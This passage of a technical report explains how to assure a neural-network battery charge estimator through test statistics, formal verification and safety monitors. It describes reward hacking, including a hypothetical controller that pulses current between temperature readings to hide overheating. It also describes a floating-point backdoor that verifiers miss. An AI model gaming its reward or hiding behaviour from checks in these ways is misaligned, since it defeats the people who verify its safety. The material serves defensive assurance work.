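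The separate dataset matters because the developers have already used the internal test data to choose among many candidate models. Suppose a battery supplier trains 20 networks, each of which fails in 1 per cent of sessions, and tests them on 100 sessions. Each network has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test. If their failures are independent, at least one of the 20 will almost certainly pass them all, and the supplier will pick one that passed.

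### What a number of passed tests supports

Let *p* now be the probability that the network fails in a charging session. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which the chance of *n* independent sessions without a failure falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 3,000 sessions without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. After one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim takes about 4,700 sessions. For small numbers, the exact formula gives:

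| Sessions without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31 per cent |
| 60 | 4.9 per cent |
| 400 | 0.75 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |

The 8 hot fast-charging sessions on aged cells therefore say very little, even if the network passes all of them.

Even 0.1 per cent is a weak result for a safety requirement. If 100,000 cars each charge 200 times a year, that rate would allow 20,000 sessions a year in which the estimate is more than 5 points too low. Showing a rate below one failure in 100 million hours would take about 300 million failure-free hours. A laboratory with 1,000 test benches running day and night would need 34 years to accumulate them.

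*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes the same objection to image datasets. An image classifier that fails once in 100 million images is not good enough if the car can tolerate only one failure in a billion.

### Why the hardware failure target does not apply

Texas Instruments (2020) lists ISO 26262's limits for random hardware failures as 10 FIT at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B and C. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours, so the ASIL D limit is one failure in 100 million hours. An assessor might mistakenly apply the 100 FIT limit to the battery network because the network carries ASIL C.

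That limit applies to random hardware failures, such as a transistor wearing out, whereas the network's errors are systematic. Rajaram (2020) explains that manufacturers leave systematic failures out of the hardware calculation and manage them through rigorous development. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) also argues that traditional software failures are not measurable as random events.

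Software can still have a meaningful failure rate. The network is fixed, but the weather, the driver and the age of the cell vary, so it fails in a definite share of charging sessions. That share depends on how people use the cars as well as on the network's weights. A supplier can estimate it, but should not add it to a transistor's failure rate, because it is not a property of the part alone.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a failure rate. Its clause on assurance arguments gives guidance on quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments. The target has to come from the analysis of the vehicle, like the permitted number of missed stop signs in the BSI example. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* says such a target can be, for example, an error rate or a probability. More guidance may follow, since DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* records that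 work on a technical report on the subject began on 2 June 2026.

For the battery, test statistics are useful for ruling out common failures in each combination of conditions. The claim that dangerous underestimates are extremely rare needs other support, such as formal proofs or a separate voltage cut-off.

### Dependent samples and changed conditions

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 sessions came from only 30 cells, with 100 sessions each. If a weakness depends on how a particular cell was made, a cell that passes once will probably pass 100 times. A common correction from survey statistics divides the number of sessions by

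$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of sessions per cell and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 sessions are worth about 144, and the bound rises from 0.1 to about 2 per cent. If the sessions on each cell always had the same result, they would be worth only 30. The correction is rough for rare failures, but it shows why a test report should state the number of cells as well as the number of sessions.

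The rule also applies only if the tests resemble use. Suppose the network fails in 5 per cent of cold sessions and in no others. If 1 per cent of the laboratory's sessions are cold, the overall failure rate there is 0.05 per cent, and the network has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. In a region where 30 per cent of sessions are cold, the same network fails in 1.5 per cent of sessions, 30 times the laboratory rate.

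Engineers can account for a change in the mix of conditions by calculating a separate bound for each combination, then recalculating the overall figure for the mix in Norway or Spain. This doesn't help with conditions that nobody listed, such as a new charger that delivers current in pulses.

### How much detail operational data needs

Suppliers may hope to collect more data from cars on the road. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how missing detail in such data affects what an assessor can conclude. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The study is a mathematical analysis with illustrative numbers and a synthetic example log.

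They used conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that the software meets its design target. The method then considers every more detailed set of beliefs that fits this statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the tests. With no failures in *n* trials, the result is

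$$\text{confidence} = \frac{a(1-t)^n}{a(1-t)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

Here *a* is the prior confidence, *t* the target failure probability and *b* the higher limit that the assessor wants to claim.

With *a* = 0.9, *t* = 1 in 10,000 and *b* = 1 in 1,000, the battery network needs about 830 failure-free sessions for 95 per cent confidence, compared with 3,000 under the simpler rule. The whole saving comes from the prior confidence of 90 per cent. The code generator's certificate does not justify that figure, so an assessor should ask what evidence does.

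Salako and Muhammad assumed 90 per cent prior confidence in a failure probability of at most about 1 in 10 billion, and required 95 per cent afterwards. As long as the monitor never failed, it made no difference whether the record distinguished the two types of failure. They then supposed that it failed once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and calculated how many more it would need to regain the lost confidence:

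| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| One failure of unknown type | Roughly 10 billion |
| The type of failure, and a minimum probability for each type | About 10 trillion |
| The type of failure, and only a minimum for both types together | No number is enough |

A record that doesn't separate failures by type gives a more optimistic answer. If a reliable monitor would almost never intervene needlessly, one needless intervention is strong evidence that this monitor is unreliable, and a record that just counts "one failure" omits that evidence. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures between types and using the lowest result.

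They also allowed for each outcome to depend on the previous one. If there was any doubt that outcomes were independent, confidence rose at first as failure-free decisions accumulated, then fell towards zero. Even unreliable software can be fairly likely to go a long time without failure if conditions stay easy, so the record may reflect the conditions more than the software.

A battery fleet's records should show whether each error in the charge estimate was high or low, along with the temperature and the version of the weights. But production cars have no reference meter, so most errors would go unrecorded. A million charging sessions without a reported failure may show only that no battery caught fire. The supplier could fit accurate current sensors to a small number of customers' cars, which would give fewer sessions but provide a charge value to compare with the estimate.

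The test results apply only while the software and its surroundings stay the same. Each set of retrained weights needs its own count, unless the supplier uses a method that accounts for the change.

### Robustness tests, searches and simulation

Counting sessions is inefficient when engineers already suspect where the network is weak. Skoglund and colleagues list several more targeted methods for AI systems, some of which suit the battery well.

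In a robustness test, engineers disturb the inputs and check whether the estimate stays within its limit. They might shift the voltage by 5 millivolts and the temperature by 2 °C in every recorded session, in the directions that lower the estimate most. Fault injection goes further and simulates broken sensors. Engineers should compare the disturbed estimate with the measured charge, because checking only that the estimate changes little can miss a constant error, such as a network that is always 9 points low.

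A gradient-based search looks for inputs that make the network's estimate wrong. It uses the network's gradient to find which small change in voltage, current or temperature lowers the estimate fastest, makes that change, and repeats. The search also needs a way to detect a wrong estimate, but a newly generated input has no measured charge to compare against. One solution is to search for violations of a partial specification, such as the rule that a rested cell at 4.15 volts or more is at least 85 per cent full. The search can miss errors that the rule does not cover, and it can spend time on readings that no real cell would produce.

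Cross-validation usually means training several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. For the battery, the engineers could leave out all sessions below 10 °C, retrain, and test on those sessions. A large error would suggest that this kind of network extrapolates badly to cold conditions. However, this tests the training method rather than the network that goes into the car, which has different weights.

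Simulation can supply conditions that are slow or dangerous to create, such as thousands of aged cells charging past full. Skoglund and colleagues require engineers to validate the whole process that generates the synthetic data and to compare that data with real data. If the simulated charge can be 2 points lower than a real cell's, engineers can accept an underestimate of at most 3 points in simulation. The comparison holds only for conditions in which they have measured real cells, and they often need the simulator for other conditions.

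### Analysing failures and changing the design

When a test fails, Skoglund and colleagues recommend assessing the risk, finding the root cause and then choosing a remedy. The cause may lie in the requirements, the data or the model. Suppose the laboratory finally fast-charges aged cells at 5 °C and the estimate is 7 points low. The obvious explanation is the gap in the coverage table, so the engineers add such sessions to the training data and retrain the model.

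If the error persists on other aged cells, more data of the same kind may not help, because the three readings may not contain enough information to tell an aged cell from a new one. The engineers could add an input that reflects age, such as the cell's measured resistance. They could also change the loss function to penalise underestimates more heavily, so that the network tends to estimate the higher charge when the readings are ambiguous. Or they could ask the vehicle team to stop charging earlier in old cars.

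Abbaspour and colleagues give a numerical example of the same loop. If the measured risk exceeds a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, engineers tighten a requirement, for example by raising a confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. They should then confirm the result on new data, because a threshold chosen to remove the failures in one dataset will perform well on that dataset.

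### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that the laboratory can collect data before it trains the network. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, by acting, observing the result and receiving a reward. A charging controller might choose the current and receive a reward for charging quickly without overheating the cell. The temperatures in its data then depend on the currents it chose. If it learns to charge more gently, it stops producing data on hot cells, and data from an earlier version no longer represents its behaviour.

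*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments about machine learning. The adapted version, AMLAS-RL, replaces fixed datasets with three plans. The training plan sets out how the controller will gain experience, including any simulator it will use. The internal test plan guides the developers' own tests. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see.

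They tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, at least 60 per cent of the time. It also had to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide with an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. The developers ran 1,000 trials with random positions. The verification team ran 500 more, plus 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle:

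| Result | Developers' tests | Random verification tests | Tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | 60.2 per cent | 60.8 per cent | 57.6 per cent |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collisions | 7.56 per cent | 5.4 per cent | 7.6 per cent |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two of the three requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advised revising the plans.

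The passing results are weak evidence that the function meets its requirements. A success rate of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 58 per cent, so it does not establish the required 60. Likewise, a function with a true rate of 60 per cent could score 57.6 per cent in 250 trials by chance. The limit of 20 time steps also applies to each mission, and an average of about 16 can include many missions that exceed it.

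Reinforcement learning also risks reward hacking, where a controller earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that always drives in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. A charging controller might learn to send short bursts of current between temperature readings, so that the measured temperature looks safe while the inside of the cell gets hotter. Testers would miss this if they judged the controller by its reward, so they need to measure the cell itself with a faster sensor than the controller's.

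## Proving properties of the network and of the deployed code

Laboratory charging sessions can test only a sample of the readings that a car can produce, but formal verification can cover all of them. For a neural network, this means that a program proves that the output stays within a given bound for every input in a given region. Small control networks are among the best candidates. The battery network has 32 hidden units and three inputs with known physical ranges, whereas a camera network has thousands of inputs.

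### Bounding an output by hand

A made-up network with two hidden units is small enough to verify on paper. Here relu(*z*) means max(0, *z*), the operation in the battery network's hidden layers:

$$y = \text{relu}(a - b) - \text{relu}(a + b - 1)$$

Let *a* lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3.

1. The smallest value of *a* − *b* is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so relu changes nothing.
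2. The value of *a* + *b* − 1 lies between −0.5 and −0.1. It is always negative, so relu turns it into 0.
3. Therefore *y* lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

These three lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs. The method is called interval arithmetic, and its bounds can become too loose as the input region grows. If *a* can go up to 0.9, *a* − *b* lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and relu(*a* + *b* − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2, so the calculation gives a range for *y* from −0.1 to 0.8. But *y* never falls below 0.1. The −0.1 combines the smallest first term, which needs *a* = 0.4, with the largest second term, which needs *a* = 0.9. An engineer trying to prove that *y* is never negative would get an inconclusive result.

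Verifiers can tighten the bound by keeping *a* and *b* as symbols and replacing relu with a straight line. Between −0.5 and 0.2, relu(*z*) is never above (2/7)(*z* + 0.5). This gives

$$y \ge (a - b) - \tfrac{2}{7}(a + b - 0.5) = \frac{5a - 9b + 1}{7}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.3, where it is about 0.04, so *y* is never negative.

Verifiers can also split the region. If *a* runs from 0.4 to 0.7, interval arithmetic gives 0.1 to 0.6. If it runs from 0.7 to 0.9, the result is 0.2 to 0.8. Together these give 0.1 to 0.8, the exact range. Verifiers can also split on a hidden unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Leading verifiers combine straight-line bounds with splitting, and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

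In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every hidden unit that could be on or off. The battery network has only three inputs, so cutting each input range into ten gives 1,000 small boxes, and in a small box most units are clearly on or off. This method does not work for networks with hundreds of inputs.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers each year in the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

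The winner's results on five sets of problems show how little size alone determines difficulty:

| Network's task | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drone stable | 6 | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
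| Classifying images (vision transformers) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying images (VGGNet16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

With 353 parameters, the battery network is close in size to the drone controller. Proofs for ACAS Xu typically took the winner about two seconds, whereas some of the original attempts on the same problems took days. But a network this small can still be hard to verify. PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 8 of the 80 drone problems, because each property involves the controller, the drone's motion and a measure of stability together.

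The aircraft-parts networks, which also take in a window of sensor readings, most resemble the 900-input estimator that Skoglund and colleagues tested. Seven verifiers solved all 62 of the aircraft-parts problems. But many of the properties concern small changes around one recorded case, and the robustness tests vary only 2 to 16 inputs. Proving a property for every possible window would be much harder.

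Verifiers can also give wrong results. Ladner and colleagues list one wrong result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an early prototype. These totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof could make an unsafe network look safe. The scoring also accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. A verifier called ACT received full marks for all 200 vision-transformer problems, at about a second each, while the winner proved only 123. The score doesn't show whether ACT has a very good method for these networks or whether some of its proofs are wrong.

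A verifier is TI2 under clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8, because a false proof would let an error pass undetected. A supplier can run two unrelated verifiers and try both on problems with known answers. One set in the competition encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, and half of the puzzles have a solution. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would make a TD1 rating much easier to defend.

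### What engineers can specify for a charge estimator

A verifier needs a property written in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. Engineers can write several for the battery network (all numbers invented):

- Limits: the estimate is always between 0 and 100 per cent, and at least 85 per cent whenever no current flows and the voltage is 4.15 volts or more.
- Monotonic response: at the same current and temperature, a higher voltage never gives a lower estimate.
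- Bounded change: if only the voltage changes, by at most 2 millivolts, the estimate moves by at most 1 percentage point.

The last two compare two estimates from the same network, so the verifier has to analyse two copies together. The competition's format for writing properties could not express this directly until a new version came out in 2026.

The input region for a proof must also be chosen carefully. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* describes the common practice of taking each input's range from the training data and allowing every combination. Sensor readings are often correlated, so this includes combinations that never occur, and a counterexample there is meaningless for certification. For example, a lithium-ion cell cannot show 4.2 volts while delivering a very large current. Battery engineers could exclude such combinations, but only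 if the controller also rejects them, because a broken sensor can produce them. They should also not copy the temperature range from the training data, because a proof can cover −20 °C even if the laboratory never measured a cell there.

Ordinary training does not guarantee a monotonic response. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks. Engineers can instead build monotonicity into the network. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) gives a sufficient condition: no weight is negative, and no hidden unit's output falls when its input rises. If the response must be monotonic only in voltage, the only weights the battery engineers need to keep non-negative are the first-layer weights on voltage and all the weights in later layers.

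With relu units, this restriction also means that the slope of the estimate cannot decrease as the voltage increases. Such a network cannot follow the curve of many lithium-ion cells, in which charge rises slowly with voltage near empty, quickly in the middle and slowly again near full. Giving each relu an upper limit solves the problem, because the units can then level off.

These properties do not ensure accurate estimates. A network that always returned 50 per cent would satisfy all of them except the 85 per cent rule. The network that was 9 points low at −20 °C could satisfy them all. For example, it would return 86 per cent for a rested cell at 4.15 volts that was really 95 per cent full, which the 85 per cent rule allows.

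The 5-point requirement compares the estimate with the true charge, which is not among the network's inputs. To prove it, engineers need a battery model *B* that they trust to predict the charge from the same readings. They could then divide the allowance:

$$s \ge B - 2 \ \text{ (proof)}, \qquad B \ge SOC - 3 \ \text{ (measurements)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \ge SOC - 5$$

The measurements now have to support the battery model *B* across all temperatures and cell ages. After retraining the network, the engineers can repeat the proof without charging any cells. But the verifier can use *B* only if it consists of operations the tool supports, such as table lookups. If an accurate enough lookup table exists, the car may not need the network.

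### Proofs about control systems

Proofs about a whole control system depend on a model in the same way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to formulate control questions for that verifier, including barrier functions, which engineers use to prove that a system never enters a dangerous state. For charging, the dangerous state is an overcharged cell, so the proof needs equations for how the cell responds to current. In the competition's drone problems, a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion supplies the equations, so the proofs are about that approximation.

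Few proofs have been published for battery, engine or braking networks, and the nearest examples come from driving functions. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) start from an abstract model of highway driving that is proved to remain collision-free indefinitely, and examine what this implies for an actual neural controller. The 2026 competition included 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control network, and α,β-CROWN gave an answer for each. In motor control, MathWorks presents a virtual sensor for an Infineon automotive chip and estimates how sensitive the sensor's predictions are to disturbed inputs, which is a weaker result than proving that the predictions stay within a bound.

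### Why a proof can fail in the car

Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the car runs C code in floating-point or integer arithmetic. Researchers call this difference the implementation gap. The same concern arises in aviation, where a report by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), treats it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees carry over from the development environment to the operational one.

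The cruise control results include a small example of this. α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples to 17. That makes 51, so at least one property received both answers, yet no tool lost points. Under the rules, a counterexample that falls short of breaking the limit by up to 0.0001 still earns points but cannot overturn a proof. The disagreement was probably about a case so close to the limit that rounding determined the result.

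Someone can also exploit the gap deliberately. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a hidden unit that computes

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

The result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where the 1 is lost in rounding. This unit is connected to a backdoor that changes the network's answers. One version classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Other versions reacted to the order in which the computer added numbers. On one graphics processor, a network was 98.11 per cent accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent when it processed one.

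Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors. They also proved that this is a general weakness. A verifier can correctly bound the exact result and still exclude a value that the deployed network produces.

An honestly trained battery network is very unlikely to contain such a unit. Its rounding errors are thousandths of a percentage point, and the hardest order backdoor did not activate in any of the environments the team tried. The result matters most when a supplier buys a trained network, or when a proof leaves no margin for rounding error.

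Szász and colleagues recommend verifying the deployed network instead of the ideal one, and expect this to require strong assumptions about the environment. They do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. The car supplier Continental (2026) has since presented two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, from its project with the University of Szeged. Both account for the order of floating-point operations.

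### Verifying the quantised model

If the car runs a quantised network, engineers can prove the property for that network directly. The verifier has to model every rounding step and saturation limit. The proof also holds for C code that matches the integer model exactly. A proof about the original network would not cover the saturated unit that made the estimate 5.6 points too low on a cold morning.

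With 8-bit inputs, the battery engineers can run all 16.8 million input combinations to get a complete table of estimates, so they do not need a verifier. A short program can then check the table against the limits, compare neighbouring voltages and measure the largest step.

Verifiers can also check networks with damaged weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool that tries to prove that a quantised network keeps its property when an attacker flips bits in its parameters. It first calculates bounds that cover all possible flips together, and if these are too loose, it converts the question into an exact optimisation problem. A random memory fault has the same effect as such an attack. The quantised battery network occupies 452 bytes, or 3,616 bits, so engineers could also flip each bit in turn and repeat the proof, which would take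 about two hours at two seconds per proof.

### Adding a proved error margin

For floating-point code, engineers can keep the proof about real numbers and add a margin for rounding. Suppose the verifier proves that the estimate is at least 85.01 per cent for a rested cell at 4.15 volts or more, and a separate calculation shows that rounding changes any estimate by at most 0.005 points. The code's estimate is then at least 85.005 per cent. The margin has to hold for every input in the region, so the largest difference seen in back-to-back tests is not enough, because an untested input could differ by more. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with the related problem of proving that small input changes cannot alter the answer of a network running in floating point.

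Calculating the margin would also expose the backdoor. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers in a sum, and the terms in the detector unit total about 34 million. Two additions in single precision give a possible error of about

$$2 \times (6 \times 10^{-8}) \times (3.4 \times 10^{7}) \approx 4$$

for a unit whose exact output is 1. An engineer who sees this will ask why the unit is there.

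A margin works less well for a property that allows no error, such as a monotonic response. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.005 points, the proof guarantees only that a higher voltage never lowers the estimate by more than 0.01 points, which is harmless for charging. With a quantisation error of 1 point, the estimate could drop by as much as 2 points.

### Fixing the order of operations

The third repair is to decide exactly how the code will calculate and prove the property for that calculation. Continental gives an example in which a verifier gets the wrong result because it adds numbers in a different order from the code. In double precision, code that adds 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right gets 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost in rounding. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets exactly 2⁵³ + 2, which is wrong for this code. If it follows the code's order, it gets an interval from 2⁵³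 to 2⁵³ + 4, which contains the code's result.

According to Szász and colleagues, this kind of bound calculation is sound for a deployed network if it follows the network's fixed order, precision and rounding rules. A battery controller suits this approach much better than a graphics processor because a single core can run the same loops in the same sequence every time. The generator has to write each sum in a defined order, and engineers have to switch off compiler options that rearrange floating-point arithmetic. A formally verified compiler such as CompCert would be a good fit. If the generated code instead calls a kernel library or an accelerator, the engineers need to know the order in which it adds.

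A fixed order of operations also preserves a monotonic response that engineers built in with non-negative weights, because neither rounding nor saturation reverses the order of two numbers. As long as the code performs the same operations in the same order and no integer overflows, a higher voltage cannot produce a lower estimate, and no margin is necessary.

### Where a faithful generator matters most

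Engineers who doubt the translation can repeat a laboratory test on the finished code, but they cannot repeat a proof about every input in a region by running samples. Back-to-back tests show that the code has the proved property only for the inputs tested. For the whole proof to apply to the code, the translation has to be correct for every input in the region.

A generator can provide this if it has an exact rule for each operation and a fixed order of arithmetic, and if the evidence about the compiler is equally strong. For the battery network, a reviewer can confirm the order of arithmetic by reading a few loops. After retraining, the engineers rerun the verifier on the new weights and check that the generator copied them correctly. The earlier evidence about the translation still applies.

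## Limiting the component with monitors and fallbacks

Tests can rule out common errors in the battery network and proofs can show that its estimate stays within bounds, but neither shows that the estimate will never be more than 5 points low. Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and prevent its errors from causing harm. Salay and colleagues thought this necessary at high ASILs, because better training data alone are unlikely to make a model's error rate low enough. They suggested, for example, letting the learned component choose only from a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours.

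### A simple component that restrains a complex one

In the usual design, a simple programmed monitor runs beside the learned component. Both receive sensor readings, and the monitor blocks or replaces the learned component's output when it leaves a safe range. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the learned component performs better in normal operation, while the strict safety requirements fall on the monitor, which is simple enough to develop to a high integrity level.

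In the running example, the monitor is a voltage cut-off. It has its own voltage sensor and disconnects the charger when the cell reaches 4.20 volts (an invented setting), regardless of the network's estimate.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists five ways to make such components acceptable: a monitor, redundant learned components, an assessment of the development process, a measured rate of dangerous failures, and a record of earlier use. Only the monitor provides assurance at the level of the whole system, while the other four aim to make the component itself trustworthy.

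### Splitting ASIL C between the network and the cut-off

Under ASIL decomposition, this design can formally lower the rating required of the network. In the 2011 edition of Part 9, ISO allows two ways to split an ASIL C requirement: ASIL B(C) with ASIL A(C), or ASIL C(C) with QM(C). The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original safety goal. In the second split, the cut-off must meet the full ASIL C, and ordinary quality management can be enough for the network. ISO recommends giving the higher rating to the safety mechanism, which is generally smaller and simpler than the function it protects.

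*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons to use decomposition. A complex element may be unable to meet a high ASIL, meeting it may cost too much, or the element may not have been developed under ISO 26262. The first reason fits the network well.

The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. If they are not, both inherit the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out, so the network must again meet ASIL C.

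ISO also requires each of the two new requirements to satisfy the original one by itself. The cut-off doesn't estimate charge, so it cannot satisfy the 5-point requirement, and the battery engineers cannot split that requirement between the network and the cut-off. They should instead split the broader requirement that charging must end before the cell becomes dangerous, which the cut-off can satisfy. The 5-point limit then belongs to the network's QM(C) share.

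The 2018 edition of Part 9, which ISO has marked for revision, still covers decomposition in clause 5. It adds annexes with example architectures and a framework for identifying dependent failures.

### Conditions the cut-off has to meet

Engineers have to show that:

- the network cannot disable the cut-off
- no single cause can make both fail
- the cut-off reacts before harm occurs
- the state it puts the car in is safe

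If the network and the cut-off share a processor, the memory and timing protections that separate a QM function from a safety function also protect the cut-off from the network. Running the cut-off on a separate processor makes it easier to show that it is protected.

Shared causes are harder to find. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* calls failures dependent when the probability of both occurring is not the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose the network's output is dangerously low in one charging session in 1,000 and the cut-off fails in one in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both occur in one session in 100 million. But if both use a voltage sensor that reads low in one session in a million, they fail together at least 100 times as often.

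Power supplies, clocks and human error can also be shared causes of failure. An engineer who misreads the cell's data sheet might put the same mistake into both the charging limit and the cut-off.

A second network would be a poor substitute for the cut-off. ISO warns that duplicated software is generally not independent enough to reduce an ASIL. Salay and colleagues suggested using different models and training sets, which helps, but both training sets could still lack cold measurements if the same laboratory supplied them.

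The reaction has to fit within the fault-tolerant time, the time between a fault and the harm it can cause if nothing intervenes. At 200 amperes, the charge of a 100 ampere-hour cell rises one percentage point every 18 seconds. If the cell becomes dangerous 4 points past full, the cut-off must happen within 72 seconds of the cell reaching full charge. Confirming the voltage over several readings and opening the switches might take one or two seconds. A monitor for a steering function could have only a fraction of a second to react.

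The fallback depends on what the car is doing. Disconnecting the charger from a parked car is safe, but disconnecting the battery on a motorway removes drive power. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) observes that the standard tacitly assumes that switching off a faulty function makes the vehicle safe. Where switching it off does not, ISO 26262 requires engineers to show that the redundant elements are sufficiently available. On the road, the battery controller might therefore limit power and fall back on coulomb counting until the driver can stop.

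The cut-off can also fail unnoticed, because it does nothing while the network works well. Ansys defines a dual-point failure as two independent faults that together violate a safety goal, such as one in a function and one in its safety mechanism. Before each charging session, the controller could feed the cut-off a false high voltage and check that it responds.

### The RISE study of a charge estimator

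Skoglund and colleagues at RISE applied the pattern to a learned charge estimator. Their monitor takes the cell's voltage and temperature as inputs and can block the estimate, so that a wrong value does not lead to thermal runaway, in which an overheating cell heats itself further. They stress that a monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, because otherwise that component keeps some of the safety requirements.

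To divide the work, they assigned each safety measure for sensors in Part 5 of ISO 26262 to the monitor or the network. Conventional measures include comparing redundant inputs, checking whether sensors agree with each other and rejecting implausible values. Three tasks remained for the learned component, with evidence from the ISO/PAS 8800 process:

| Task | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Detect abnormal behaviour during operation | Stuck at a plausible value, oscillation |
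| Compare outputs with expected values, using test patterns | Stuck at a plausible value, offset |
| Respond properly to invalid sensor inputs | Out-of-range signal |

All four sensor failure modes appear in this table, so the monitor did not completely remove any of them from the learned component's side.

They then tested how faulty inputs affect such an estimator, using a publicly available LSTM recurrent network with 900 inputs scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as 64-bit floating-point numbers. In each run, they held one bit of the voltage, current or temperature readings at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge. They tested bits 3 to 64, for a total of 62 × 3 × 2 = 372 faults, and left out the first two bits because the resulting numbers could crash the program.

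Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. When bits were stuck at 0, the temperature faults changed the input data most but the estimates least. The size of a disturbance in the data was therefore a poor predictor of its effect, which Skoglund and colleagues attribute to how the network weights its inputs.

The effect of each fault also depended on the bit and the value. Bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number. For scaled values between 0.25 and 1, bits 3 to 10 are already 1, so holding them at 1 changes nothing. Holding bit 11 at 1 turns 0.4 into 1.6, and holding bit 12 at 1 turns 0.75 into 1.5. Bit 11 is already 1 for values from 0.5 up to 1, so the voltage fault in that bit had a large effect only below about 44 per cent charge, where the scaled voltage was below 0.5.

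A programmed range check would catch both examples, because 1.6 and 1.5 lie outside the scaled range. Faults that hold a bit at 0 are harder to detect. If bit 3 is stuck at 0, a scaled voltage of 0.75 becomes practically zero, which is a valid reading for a nearly empty cell. The monitor can catch this only if it has its own voltage reading.

The study used only one network, suited to room temperature, and one public dataset with six discharge cycles for training and no charging data. Skoglund and colleagues consider the results illustrative for charging as well, but did not test this. The small effect of temperature faults may not apply to other estimators, since a network trained at 25 °C can learn little about how temperature matters. The study also compared the disturbed estimates with the undisturbed ones, not with the true charge. Most importantly, it left testing the monitor for future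 work, so the experiments show that the estimator needs protection from faulty inputs, but not that this monitor provides it.

### The cut-off and the cold-weather error

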